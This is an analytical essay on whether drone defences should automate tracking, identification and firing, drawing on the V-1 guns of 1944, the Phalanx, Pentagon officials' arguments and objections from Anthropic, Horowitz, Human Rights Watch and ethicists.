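# Fully autonomous weapons and drone defence: the case for automatic tracking and the objections

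## How a drone defence works and which steps a machine can take

An autonomous weapon, in the broad sense, is one that can pick out and attack targets once someone has activated it, without a person approving each attack. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly to protect ships and bases from incoming missiles, and cheap drones have given them a reason to want more. A drone, which militaries call an uncrewed aerial system (UAS), is an aircraft with no crew on board. A drone defence combines sensors, weapons and software to find drones and stop them.

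A drone defence works in a fixed order. Sensors first detect an object in the air. The system then tracks the object, which means following it and predicting its path. The next step is to identify whether the object is a drone, a bird or an aircraft, and whether it is hostile. If it is hostile, a person or a machine decides to attack that particular object (target selection) and engages it with an effector, the part of the defence that stops the drone, such as a gun or a jammer. Finally, the defenders check whether the attack worked. A machine can take any of these steps, and machines have taken some of them since 1944.

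### The drones

*Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Watling and Bronk, 2024), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes the problem in detail. It draws on first-hand observation of drones and air defences in Ukraine and on exercises. The smallest drones it covers are quadcopters and first-person-view drones, which weigh under 20 pounds in the US classification. A pilot steers a first-person-view drone by radio, using the picture from its camera, and can fly it straight into a target. At the heavy end is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia uses against Ukraine. It follows a pre-programmed route, can cover hundreds of kilometres and explodes on arrival, so it is called a "one-way attack drone".

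Drones are slow targets by the standards of air defence. Watling and Bronk put their speed far below that of the aircraft and missiles that older systems have to shoot down, many of which fly near or above the speed of sound. Even the V-1, the German flying bomb of 1944, had a theoretical speed of about 400 miles per hour, according to *The Defense of Antwerp Against the V-1 Missile* (1971), a US Army staff college thesis. Late detection shortens the time defenders have to respond, because a small drone near the ground shows up on radar only at short range. Conventional air-defence radars also filter out slow objects to keep the display readable. When a crew opens the filter to let drones through, many false returns also appear.

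In August 2023 Watling and Bronk observed, through Ukrainian systems, between 1,000 and 1,300 Russian reconnaissance drones a day over Ukrainian positions. A saturation attack sends more objects at a defence than it can handle in the time it has, and the drones need not cooperate to do this. In Ukraine, as of 2024, many flew at the same target without exchanging data. Watling and Bronk expected drones that coordinate their own flight to follow soon. They propose shooting earlier, over a long stretch of the drones' route. Ukraine does this with about 50,000 people in mobile groups, so a defender with enough distance and manpower can use them, as well as automation, to gain time.

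### Detecting and tracking

Most drone detection relies on four types of sensor. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Counter-Drone Systems* (2019) describes each in one line, and Watling and Bronk add their strengths and weaknesses.

| Sensor | What it picks up | Strength | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Radio pulses that bounce off the drone | Range, speed and bearing, precise enough to aim a weapon | Its own transmissions give away its position |
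| Radio-frequency sensor | Signals between the drone and its operator | Notices most reconnaissance drones, sometimes also their type and place | Finds little when a drone sends and receives little |
| Camera, visible-light or infrared | Shape, contrast and heat | Shows the silhouette; a built-in laser can measure range | Short reach, and poor in fog, rain or dust |
| Microphone | Noise of the motor and of the airframe in the air | Cheap, silent and reliable for a first warning | One microphone gives direction only, with too much delay to aim a gun |

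Because of these limits, a defence usually works in two stages. A sensor that covers a wide area first gives a rough bearing. A more precise sensor, such as a camera with a laser rangefinder or a fire-control radar, then turns to that bearing and tracks the object accurately enough to aim a weapon. Software does nearly all of this. It distinguishes propeller noise from other noise and drones from birds, and it follows the object as it moves.

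At this stage, the person mostly watches. Tom Konicki of Honeywell Aerospace told Military Times that operators of some systems have to monitor six to eight separate screens. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because his company sells software that merges the feeds into one display. But the cluttered radar displays that Watling and Bronk describe put a similar load on a crew.

### Identifying

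Identification contains two judgements. One concerns what the object is and what it is doing; the other, whose it is.

It is harder to infer a drone's mission from its type than a crewed aircraft's, because the same drone airframe can carry a camera or a bomb. Watling and Bronk therefore recommend comparing radio emissions, flight path, silhouette and sound. A drone that transmits constantly is probably observing if it hovers, and is probably a piloted attack drone heading for a target if it flies low on a fixed course. The comparison usually needs two or three sensors, and can be made by an operator or by a "logic engine", a program with rules for ranking threats. People can often tell drone types apart by sound after little training, while a machine needs a large library of recordings and a good algorithm.

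Telling friend from foe is the weaker step, for both people and machines. A larger drone can carry an encrypted transponder that replies to a coded signal from its own side's defences. Most small drones can't carry or power one, and too many units launch them for any headquarters to keep count. Watling and Bronk report that, in Ukraine, each side's own air defences have caused a large proportion of its losses of larger drones. In January 2024, American air defenders in Jordan assumed an incoming attack drone was friendly, and it killed three soldiers.

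A machine can misclassify objects in strange ways, and a wrong label can lead to a wrong engagement. During a large US exercise in March 2024, Watling and Bronk saw a counter-drone system classify friendly troops' personal radios as drones and promptly knock out the whole squadron's communications. They do not say whether anyone approved the jamming.

### Selecting, engaging and checking

When several hostile drones are in the air, the defence has to rank them and match each to an effector. A poor match is expensive. In 2017 Israel had to bring down a drone with a Patriot missile, which costs millions of dollars. Again, either an operator or a program can do the ranking.

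A jammer transmits on the frequencies that the drone's receiver uses, so that the pilot's commands no longer get through. It can cover a wide area and costs little per use, but it may also disrupt friendly radios. Guns destroy the drone physically, but hitting it requires an accurate estimate of its range and speed. Watling and Bronk call it "a terrible strategy" to rely on soldiers with rifles, since a person can hardly judge the range of a small, erratic object by eye. Yet they once saw a remotely operated heavy machine gun defeat a drone within five single shots. Software can set this kind of gun mounting to track drones by camera. This is a single observation, but the difference from rifle fire is hard to explain without the machine's aim.

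The newer effectors depend on tracking at least as much. A laser must stay on one drone until the beam burns through it, and it loses power in rain, fog and dust. A high-powered microwave weapon emits a cone of energy that can disable several drones close together, but it poses a greater risk to friendly electronics. Interceptor drones fly into or close to the target, preferably guided by a ground sensor. Heat-seeking shoulder-fired missiles work poorly against the smallest drones, whose electric motors give off too little heat.

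Jamming the radio link works against piloted drones but not against those on a pre-programmed route, a gap that matters a good deal for the argument about automation. The link carries a pilot's commands to the drone and usually its video back. Without it, the pilot can no longer control the drone, and many types then turn back to base. A drone on a pre-programmed route needs no commands, but it still has to know where it is, so a defender can disrupt its satellite navigation instead. Without that signal, a drone with gyroscopes and accelerometers (inertial navigation) flies on but drifts off course over time. Watling and Bronk think that jamming remains worthwhile because it reduces the number of drones the guns have to deal with. The rest are left to the effectors that destroy their targets, and with those a misidentification can destroy an aircraft or kill someone rather than only cut a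 radio connection.

The last step is to check whether the attempt to stop the drone worked. A falling wreck shows that it did, but a jammed drone may only change course, and a person or a machine has to keep tracking it to find out whether it is leaving. Until then, the effector cannot safely switch to another target.

Systems differ in how much of this sequence runs without a person, and outsiders can rarely check. In *Dedrone builds on C-UAS capabilities to tackle Group 3 drone threat*, Dedrone, a maker of drone defences, told Cushman that its control software covers every step from detection and tracking to identification and jamming. Software that links all the steps may still wait for an operator before the last one. Watts used public documents to catalogue automated functions in air defences around the world. He concluded in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary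 inquiry in 2023, that the operator's role in authorising a strike generally cannot be verified from such documents.

### The guns of 1944

Automatic tracking is older than the digital computer. In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1s, small pilotless jet aircraft carrying about 1,900 pounds of explosive, at London. British and American anti-aircraft guns at first destroyed fewer than one in ten of the V-1s they engaged. Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'* recounts that Air Marshal Roderick Hill, the commander of Britain's air defence, ordered almost 1,000 guns to the coast in mid-July. Over the next seven weeks, the share of engaged V-1s that the guns destroyed rose from 10 per cent to 74 per cent.

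Part of the improvement came from a new American radar, the SCR-584, which worked with an electrical computer called the M-9 director. *The Defense of Antwerp Against the V-1 Missile* describes how the two were later used together to defend the Belgian port. The radar could detect a target at 70,000 yards. From 32,000 yards inward it could follow the target's bearing and elevation automatically, while an operator tracked the range by hand. The director then calculated where to aim. If a target is at position *p* and moves with velocity *v*, and the shell needs *t* seconds to arrive, the gun must point so that the shell arrives at *p* + *vt*. Since *t* depends on the aiming point, the director had to find an aiming point and a flight time that were consistent with each other. It also allowed for gravity, and sent the direction, elevation and fuze setting to the guns by wire.

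The formula holds only if the target keeps its course, which the V-1 did almost perfectly. Automatic tracking was only one reason for the guns' success. They also had a clearer field of fire on the coast, and their electrically powered mountings turned faster than hand-driven ones. Their shells had a new proximity fuze, a tiny radio that set off the charge near the target. By one estimate, this fuze was seven times as lethal against V-1s as the one it replaced.

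People still had to identify the targets. The V-1 was easy to recognise by eye, and its steady flight made it stand out to radar operators. Hill ordered fighters over the coastal gun belt to stay above 5,000 feet and other aircraft above 10,000, so the gunners could fire freely at anything that came in below. Gun crews still did the firing. The success of 1944 is therefore good evidence for automatic aim under a strict airspace rule, but there is no such rule on a battlefield where friendly and hostile drones mix at the same height.

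### Phalanx and its switch

The Phalanx, a radar-directed 20-millimetre gun, took over the remaining steps. The US Navy first installed it in 1980 as a ship's last protection against missiles that have got past its other defences. *MK 15* (2021), the Navy's fact sheet on the gun, lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and "kill assessment" as functions Phalanx can perform by itself. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of firing. A version that entered service in 1999 added a camera-type sensor, and the Navy now lists drones among the gun's targets.

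The crew controls the gun from a local panel or from a remote one in the combat information centre, where a warship's crew gathers sensor data and directs weapons. The gun has two main modes. In manual mode, the system finds and tracks an object, classifies it as a threat and recommends firing, but the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer program identifies the threat, opens fire and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The operator can break off an engagement with an override but does not approve each shot. Switching to automatic mode authorises the gun to fire at whatever the program classifies as a threat until somebody switches back.

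In manual mode the human is *in* the loop, because the weapon does not fire until a person approves the target. In automatic mode with someone watching, the human is *on* the loop, where the weapon fires by itself and the person can stop it. If nobody is watching, or nobody can step in, the human is *out of* the loop, which is roughly what "fully autonomous" means in public debate. The same gun can operate in any of these ways, depending on its setting and on who is at the panel. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) cites a count of at least thirty countries with human-supervised defensive systems of roughly this kind, so supervised automatic fire was common well before the present wave of drones.

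### Three separate delegations

Armed forces can automate tracking, identification and permission to fire separately, and they have combined them in different ways. The gunners of 1944 left most of the tracking to machines but still identified targets and decided when to fire. In manual mode, a Phalanx tracks the object and assesses the threat, and a sailor decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the Phalanx also makes the decision to fire.

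Automatic tracking, automatic identification and automatic permission to fire each need different evidence. The case for tracking is close to arithmetic, because nobody can work out by eye where a small drone will be when the shot arrives (*p* + *vt*), and a machine that does it badly will mostly miss. Automatic identification needs proof that the machine can tell a hostile drone from a friendly one, or from a soldier's radio, at least as well as the people it would replace. Automatic permission to fire also needs evidence that waiting for a person would let drones through, and that this loss outweighs the wrong engagements a person would have stopped. Showing that drones are too many and too quick for hand-aimed guns makes the case for automatic tracking, but not for automatic identification or permission to fire.

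## The case that drone defence needs automatic identification and tracking

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued for automatic drone defence by describing hundreds of drones attacking a military base at night while everyone is asleep. No person could fight off so many, he said, but an AI-guided laser could. He described this scenario to Pirate Wires (2026) while explaining why contract talks with the AI company Anthropic had failed. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported that on a podcast the same week he asked who could oppose such a laser if it shot down drones "autonomously" while soldiers slept.

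Drones already endanger bases. Days before the podcast, a drone strike on a base in Kuwait killed six American soldiers. The number of drones in Michael's example is more of a forecast. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study of US drone defences, describes a series of attacks on American bases in October 2023 that involved only one or two drones each, though some still got through and injured troops.

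"Autonomously" here means that the laser itself would track the drones, identify them as hostile and fire. Michael didn't say whether anyone would be awake at a control panel. A base under threat would presumably keep a crew on watch, and if that crew could stop the laser, it would be a supervised weapon, like a Phalanx in automatic mode. The laser would protect the sleeping soldiers, who wouldn't be operating it in any case.

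In the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), a host asked Michael how confident he was that the AI would not make mistakes. Michael answered that it depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a laser fails to hit a drone, it has "just missed the drone", so he would tolerate errors there. In a densely populated area he would accept less risk, and he added that the military did not consider a system ready for use if it posed a real risk to civilians. So he wants more autonomy where errors would do little harm and less where they would do a lot. But he did not address the possibility that the laser could hit something other than a hostile drone, such as a friendly helicopter.

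A laser is also poorly suited to stopping hundreds of drones because, as Pettyjohn and Campbell point out, it can engage only one at a time. If each drone took five seconds (a figure chosen only for illustration), a hundred drones would keep one laser busy for more than eight minutes, even if nobody had to approve each shot. Removing the human decision saves time only when the weapon could have used that time to fire. Pettyjohn and Campbell think high-power microwaves are the only technology that appears able to stop large swarms of small drones at once.

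### Ninety seconds to hit a missile

Michael's second example comes from Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield with some weapons in orbit. China launches a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, and an interceptor in space has 90 seconds to hit it. When Michael repeated the example to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026, he explained that the 90 seconds run from the launch until the missile separates into decoys and several munitions, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

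Michael gives two reasons for automation. Before the missile separates, a person can't react fast enough, and it would be impractical to station people in space to find the missile and shoot at it. After it separates, an operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" between the real warhead and the decoys. He suggests that AI could tell them apart and could also choose a weapon to suit the trajectory.

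He considers an automatic shot low-risk in this case because it takes place in space, against something heading for the people who fire. That seems fair for an interceptor in orbit, which has no bystanders or friendly aircraft around it. But friendly helicopters, jets and drones fly over a military base, with troops underneath and perhaps a town nearby, so the missile example tells us little about the risk there. Defenders can also mistake a small drone for a bird or one of their own drones, whereas few things move like a hypersonic missile.

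Another of Michael's arguments for machine identification is that people misidentify aircraft too. On All-In he mentioned a case in which a Kuwaiti aircraft, lacking the means to identify an American one, hit it by mistake. He compared automated weapons to self-driving cars, which look frightening but could save lives. If machines identified aircraft more accurately than people, that would be a reason to use them even when there was plenty of time. Michael says AI has not reached that level, and he doesn't know when it will.

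### General Murray and the uncrewed target

General John Murray made a similar argument about drone swarms in 2021, when he commanded Army Futures Command, the US Army organisation responsible for modernisation. Strictly, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, but officials often use the word for any large group. In *Autonomous Weapons May Fire Without Humans .. But Only on Defense*, Osborn quotes Murray telling a think-tank audience that a human might have to make the first decision against a swarm. Murray doubted that any human could keep up after that.

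At another event, covered by Asia Times, Murray described a swarm of a hundred drones, some carrying weapons and others observing, jamming or commanding. He asked whether a person could pick out the ones that need engaging and then make a hundred separate decisions. With the swarm three kilometres away, he said, nobody would have 30 seconds to stand around a map and discuss it.

If *n* drones approach and a person needs *t* seconds to approve each shot, the approvals take *n* × *t* seconds, which must fit within the time *T* before the drones arrive. At three seconds each, a hundred approvals take five minutes. A faster operator or a second one reduces the total time, but a larger swarm soon raises it again.

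The multiplication applies only if a person approves each drone separately. With group approval, one human decision permits fire on a defined set of tracked objects, and the time needed is closer to *t* than to *n* × *t*. This would still take longer than approving a single drone, since the person should check what is in the set. Murray's remark about a human making the "first decision" is compatible with group approval. His arithmetic therefore counts against a hundred separate approvals much more than it counts against requiring any human approval.

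Murray also asked how much human involvement a "non-lethal" decision needs. A drone has nobody on board, so destroying one kills no one. In The National Interest's *Drone Swarms Could Be Too Fast to Handle. Is AI the Answer?*, he wondered whether a machine could initially decide which effectors to use against a swarm and in what order. He insisted that a human must take part in the decision to use a weapon meant to kill a person.

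"Non-lethal" here describes the intended target, not the weapon. A shell that bursts next to a drone can injure people below. And if a defence system mistakes a light aircraft for a drone and shoots it down, the decision was lethal despite the label. Murray's exception for uncrewed targets therefore depends on the machine having identified the target correctly.

Murray supported his case with two weapons that the Army already uses. One is C-RAM, which defends against incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It fires based on its radar, pausing when the radar picture shows a conflict and resuming when the conflict clears. Asia Times reports that it has made more than 375 successful intercepts with no friendly fire or collateral damage. The other is the Patriot missile system, which a crew can set to engage automatically. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the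 Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, makes the same point about the Phalanx, a ship's gun. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says that an operator can switch the gun to automatic when too many missiles are coming in.

These precedents show that armed forces already accept automatic fire when the threat is fast and easy to recognise. A mortar shell, for example, follows an arc that no friendly aircraft would fly. Automatic fire has a worse record when friendly and hostile objects look alike to the system. Asia Times notes that Patriot batteries killed three American and British pilots by mistake in 2003.

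Murray compared how accurately soldiers and algorithms identify targets. The Army used to show tank gunners flash cards of different tanks, and a 19-year-old who named 80 per cent correctly was allowed to fire a tank's main gun. Murray said that experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent. However, 80 per cent was a pass mark, so many gunners may have scored higher, and both figures concern ground vehicles rather than small drones. Murray used the comparison to argue for an algorithm that recommends a target to a human, who then decides.

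### Automation on both sides

Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, predicts in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) that autonomy will make massive drone swarms possible. These swarms will shift constantly and overwhelm people's ability to respond, he writes, and defenders will then turn to more autonomy themselves. On this view, the pressure to automate comes from the opponent, and no single country can remove it by holding back.

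Michael and Murray both rely on this reasoning. Michael said on All-In that China already has drone swarms because it can force manufacturers to make their drones work together. Murray claimed that Russia and China were having no such ethical debate. Scharre is more cautious than either. He warns that people who hand more tasks to machines will no longer be able to supervise them effectively, and he wants the military to adopt AI quickly while keeping it under human control. His essay is good support for the forecast that defences will become more automatic, but it doesn't show that automatic fire would be safe.

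Ukraine has gone furthest in putting the argument into practice. In June 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced an interceptor drone that automates 95 per cent of the process from launch to the destruction of a Shahed. Levytska (2026) reports in *Technology for autonomous interception of Shahed drones created in Ukraine* his claim that it had passed combat testing in the Kharkiv region. The operator watches the target move in real time, selects it and gives the command to engage. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it and locks on without further help. Fedorov said such technology allows faster responses to large-scale attacks.

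The 95 per cent figure comes from a minister whose government supports the project, so it deserves some caution, but the division of labour between operator and machine is fairly clear. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes the human part as a single click in the software. That click selects the target before the interceptor has a close view of it. The machine makes its own identification near the end of the flight.

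Euromaidan Press also reports two changes in Russian attack drones. The jet-powered Geran-4 reaches 500 to 600 kilometres per hour, which leaves defenders less time. Russian manufacturers have also begun to fit jammers to attack drones to defeat Ukraine's cheaper interceptors. If a jammer cuts the link between an interceptor and its pilot, the interceptor has to steer itself over the last stretch, so it needs automatic tracking however quickly the pilot reacts.

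### The argument in six premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Defenders have little time between detecting a drone and their last chance to stop it.
2. Drones arrive in such numbers that people can't deal with them one by one.
3. Jamming does not stop all of them, so the defence has to destroy the rest.
4. People can't reliably tell the targets apart by eye.
5. The target is a machine, so an automatic shot puts few people at risk.
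6. Adversaries will automate, whatever one's own side decides.

Pettyjohn and Campbell supply much of the detail for the first four. Defenders usually have only minutes to complete every step from detection to assessment. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* cites the Ukrainian commander Syrskyi as saying that interceptor drones of all kinds destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, which is over 110 a day. That is a heavy load, although a daily average doesn't show how many arrived at once.

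Jamming can fail even when a drone isn't flying a pre-programmed route. Some Russian and Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Others guide themselves during the final approach, or have radios that hop between frequencies. Cables can tangle in vegetation and better radios cost more, so jamming still works against many common drones.

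Telling friendly drones from enemy ones by eye is hardest when both sides fly the same commercial models, as they do in Ukraine. Crews can also use a drone's radio signals and sound to identify it. Pettyjohn and Campbell name identification as a step that AI could speed up.

The premises do different work for each of the three delegations:

| Premise | Automatic tracking | Automatic identification | Firing without approval |
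|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Little time | Supports it | Supports it | Needed |
| 2. Many targets | Supports it | Supports it | Needed, unless time is too short for even one decision |
| 3. Jamming fails | Supports it, because the other effectors need precise aim | No direct support | Helps a little, by removing an alternative |
| 4. Eyes cannot discriminate | Supports it for range and speed | Supports it, if the machine does better | Helps, because approval by someone who can't tell the targets apart is worth less |
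| 5. Low risk to people | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| 6. Adversaries automate | Only through faster or larger attacks | Only through faster or larger attacks | Only through faster or larger attacks |

Michael and Murray both put weight on China, so the last row may look unfair to them. An opponent's automation matters to a drone defence because it changes the attack, and a Chinese swarm that coordinates itself would make the first two premises more pressing. But American machines would not get better at telling a drone from a helicopter if China let its own defences fire without approval.

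### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The premises can lead to the weak conclusion that machines must track drones, identify each object and rank the threats so that people can keep up, or to the strong one that machines must be free to fire without a person approving the target. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, described both possibilities in ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021). He said that against hundreds or thousands of drones, a system should work as fast as possible, either to give the operator options for using weapons or to "operate within a set of parameters", and he left the choice between them to policy.

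The first four premises make a good case for the weak conclusion. That conclusion also requires the machine to identify drones at least as well as the crew could in the same time, but a wrong label is only a suggestion until somebody acts on it. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend using AI to process sensor data and speed up command and control, and a crew could use it for both while keeping the decision to fire. The Ukrainian interceptor automates more, since it controls the whole flight after the click, but a person still chooses the target.

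For the strong conclusion, even all six premises are not enough. It needs three more:

7. Human approval is what holds up the defence, rather than late detection, slow aim or a shortage of effectors.
8. Group approval, or permission given shortly before the attack, would not save enough time.
9. The drones that get through while a crew decides would do more harm than the wrong engagements that the crew would prevent.

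The seventh premise does not hold for a laser that is still burning through one drone while the operator approves the next. The eighth premise is easy to overlook because Murray's hundred decisions and Michael's sleeping base both suggest that the only options are to approve every shot or none.

The ninth can be written as an inequality. Suppose that waiting for approval lets *L* extra drones through, each doing harm *h* on average, and that approval prevents *W* wrong engagements, each of which would have done harm *w*. Firing without approval is then the better choice only if

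*L* × *h* > *W* × *w*

The fifth premise, low risk to people, is the claim that the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero. That may be true in orbit, where there is hardly anything else to hit. Over a base, *w* can be the loss of a crewed aircraft, so even a small *W* matters a lot. The left-hand side can also be large, because one drone that reaches a barracks can kill many people. The fact that the intended target is a machine doesn't determine the size of either side.

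Michael defends the strong conclusion only for cases such as the laser and the space interceptor, where he thinks the risk is low. Later in 2026 he told a conference that the military must have "appropriate human judgment at every level", as Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* reported. The two positions are compatible if that judgment lies in deciding when and where to switch the laser on, but not if a human has to judge each target.

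## The objections: unreliable AI, lost human control and exceptions that spread

The talks in which Michael described the sleeping base ended in a public quarrel. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and analyse documents. The Pentagon already used Claude on classified networks for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In February 2026 it demanded the right to use the model for every lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

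In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He argued that such weapons would put American troops and civilians at risk, and that the guardrails they need don't exist yet. But he called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and conceded that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" for national defence.

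In an interview the next day (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*), Amodei said Anthropic was not categorically against fully autonomous weapons. He said they were unreliable because AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. They might fire on their own side, kill a civilian or lack the judgment a soldier would show. Anthropic had offered to build prototypes with the Pentagon in a closed test environment, but he said officials were not interested unless they could do whatever they wanted from the beginning.

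This objection no longer applies once the machines are reliable enough, but Amodei didn't say what error rate would qualify. Without a figure, a supplier and a buyer can keep disagreeing about whether the technology is ready. His statement still deserves some weight, because a company knows its own product well and rarely turns down business by calling it unreliable. But the statement covers only that product, and drone defences mostly use other technology.

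### The software inside the weapon

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, agrees with Amodei that language models are not ready for use in autonomous weapons. He told Schneider that he can hardly imagine a weapon that uses one passing the Pentagon's own review, which is why, he says, the Pentagon wasn't asking Anthropic for one. He thinks the two sides fell out over something that the Pentagon might request one day.

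Horowitz expects weapons to use much narrower software. Engineers train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, on a large and very specific set of pictures, for example of Russian tanks. The weapon flies to an area, switches on its sensor and uses the classifier to check the objects it detects. If an object isn't classified as a Russian tank, the weapon moves on to the next one. Older systems such as the Phalanx don't need this kind of classifier because they follow fixed rules.

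Narrow software is easier to test than a language model. Evaluators can show a tank classifier thousands of tanks and other vehicles and count the mistakes. A language model accepts almost any input and can produce almost any output, so evaluators have no comparable set of cases to run through. Horowitz says working out how to evaluate these models for safety-critical uses is still a challenge.

For drone defence, his reply answers most of Amodei's argument as Amodei put it. A system that combines radar tracks with a trained classifier should be judged on its own error record, not on the faults of chatbots. But specialised systems also make mistakes, as the 2024 exercise showed when a purpose-built counter-drone system mistook friendly soldiers' radios for drones.

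Horowitz's claim that the Pentagon wasn't asking is harder to accept in full. On a podcast covered by SecurityWeek, Michael said he needed AI for Golden Dome and wanted a partner who would work with him on autonomy. Pirate Wires reports that he does not deny wanting autonomous weapons. Yet *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said during the same dispute that the department had no interest in deploying them. The two officials may have meant different things. Horowitz complains that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means and faults Anthropic for using the phrase. In any case, permission for all lawful purposes would have covered future requests as well as present ones.

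Horowitz also has some sympathy for a technical safeguard that people raised during the dispute, which is to supply a model only through the "cloud". The model then runs in a distant data centre and not at the "edge", meaning on the weapon itself. An autonomous weapon generally has to work without a data link, so this restriction keeps the model out of such weapons. That makes sense for a munition that flies through jamming. It makes less sense for a laser on a base, the example Michael likes to use, because the laser stays in place and can be connected by cable to as large a computer as the base can house.

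Horowitz also trusts the military's incentives, because soldiers whose lives depend on their weapons want them to work. This is a good reason to expect a base commander to insist on a laser that hits drones. The incentive to protect a light aircraft passing nearby is weaker, since its pilot has no say in what the base buys.

### Who answers for a mistake

Even a very good machine will sometimes kill the wrong person. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by the international campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, examines who could then be held to account. A commander is guilty of a war crime if he orders one, or if he knew or should have known that subordinates were committing one and failed to act. But a machine has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. A court can't punish the weapon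 itself, and the programmers didn't intend the death. In the United States, legal immunities also protect the armed forces and their contractors from most civil claims.

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns alongside Human Rights Watch, stresses that a weapon that chooses its own targets may do things its users did not foresee. The risk is greater when two automated systems face each other, since neither side can test its software against the other's in advance. Unpredictability also weakens accountability, because it is hard to blame a commander for something he could not have expected.

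Horowitz answers that the law already requires a responsible human for every use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous missile. A trained commander decides to activate the weapon where he believes its use is lawful, and he answers for that decision. Horowitz gives the example of a radar-hunting missile from the 1980s, which a pilot fires at what he believes is a legitimate radar. Nobody controls the missile after that, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school.

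This doesn't fully answer Human Rights Watch, which accepts that somebody ought to be responsible but doubts that a court could convict anyone when no one intended or foresaw the death. However, a criminal conviction is only one form of accountability. Armed forces can discipline a careless commander and governments can pay compensation without proving a war crime. The gap in accountability seems real in criminal law and smaller elsewhere, and its size depends greatly on how much the commander could foresee. A commander who switches on a gun for twenty minutes at one base, with a list of friendly flights, can foresee far more than one who sends a weapon to search a city for a week.

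### Whether machine killing is wrong in itself

Some critics would object to letting a weapon kill people even if it were reliable and a commander answered for it, because they believe only a human being can understand what it means to take a life. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, attacks this view in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that the critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and always does what he has decided to do. Heller draws on decades of psychological research into how bias, fear, anger and exhaustion distort people's judgment, especially in combat. He expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do.

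Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who both write on the ethics of war, replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that he puts too much faith in technology. Their criticism has some merit. Heller is right that critics should not measure machines against an ideal soldier, but he compares real soldiers with machines that nobody has yet built.

Their deeper objection applies even to autonomous weapons that hit only the people they are supposed to hit. In an earlier article, *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz examine the history of systematic killing and conclude that a lack of emotion is no safeguard. Killing by orderly procedure has encouraged people to treat victims as objects to be processed and has weakened the killers' sense that they are making a moral choice. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons would have both effects.

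The central question is whether a machine that killed fewer innocent people than soldiers do would still wrong the people it killed. Heller's argument implies that the lives saved matter more than who or what does the killing. Horowitz comes close to this when he asks why anyone would prefer an 18-year-old on his fifth cigarette to a system that hits the right target more often, provided a human remains accountable. Renic and Schwarz would say that this comparison leaves out how automatic killing affects the people who order it, who may come to order more of it. Their objection is partly a prediction about behaviour, so evidence could count for or against it, but it would be hard to test before such weapons are common.

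### When nobody is on board

Little of this dispute concerns shooting down an uncrewed aircraft. Destroying an enemy drone violates no one's dignity, and no court needs to hold anyone responsible for it. The objections about human control count against automatic drone defence only if it may hit people by accident, or if its users may later decide to target people.

Crewed aircraft are the clearest case. If an automatic defence mistakes a helicopter for a drone and fires, Human Rights Watch's concern about accountability applies fully, as does PAX's about unpredictability. The moral objection applies only in part, because nobody decided that a machine should kill people, although somebody let it decide whether anyone was aboard. Heller's evidence about human judgment is also relevant, since frightened operators at night can make the same mistake.

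People hit by falling debris are in a different position, because neither a machine nor a soldier selected them as targets. The question is whether the defenders took enough care over where they fired, and it is the same for a gun fired by hand. Human approval helps these people only if the person approving the shot checks what lies below. Software could also help, for instance by blocking fire over any town marked on its map.

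A radio-frequency sensor can sometimes locate a drone's pilot. Defenders have an obvious interest in striking that location, since a pilot who survives will launch another drone. But a system that passes the location directly to an attack drone or an artillery battery is being used to kill people, not just to destroy drones. The pilot may be in an apartment block, or may be a hobbyist who has strayed too close to the base. All the objections that don't apply to shooting down a drone therefore apply to a strike on its pilot. If automatic fire is permitted because the target is a machine, that permission must cover only the drone.

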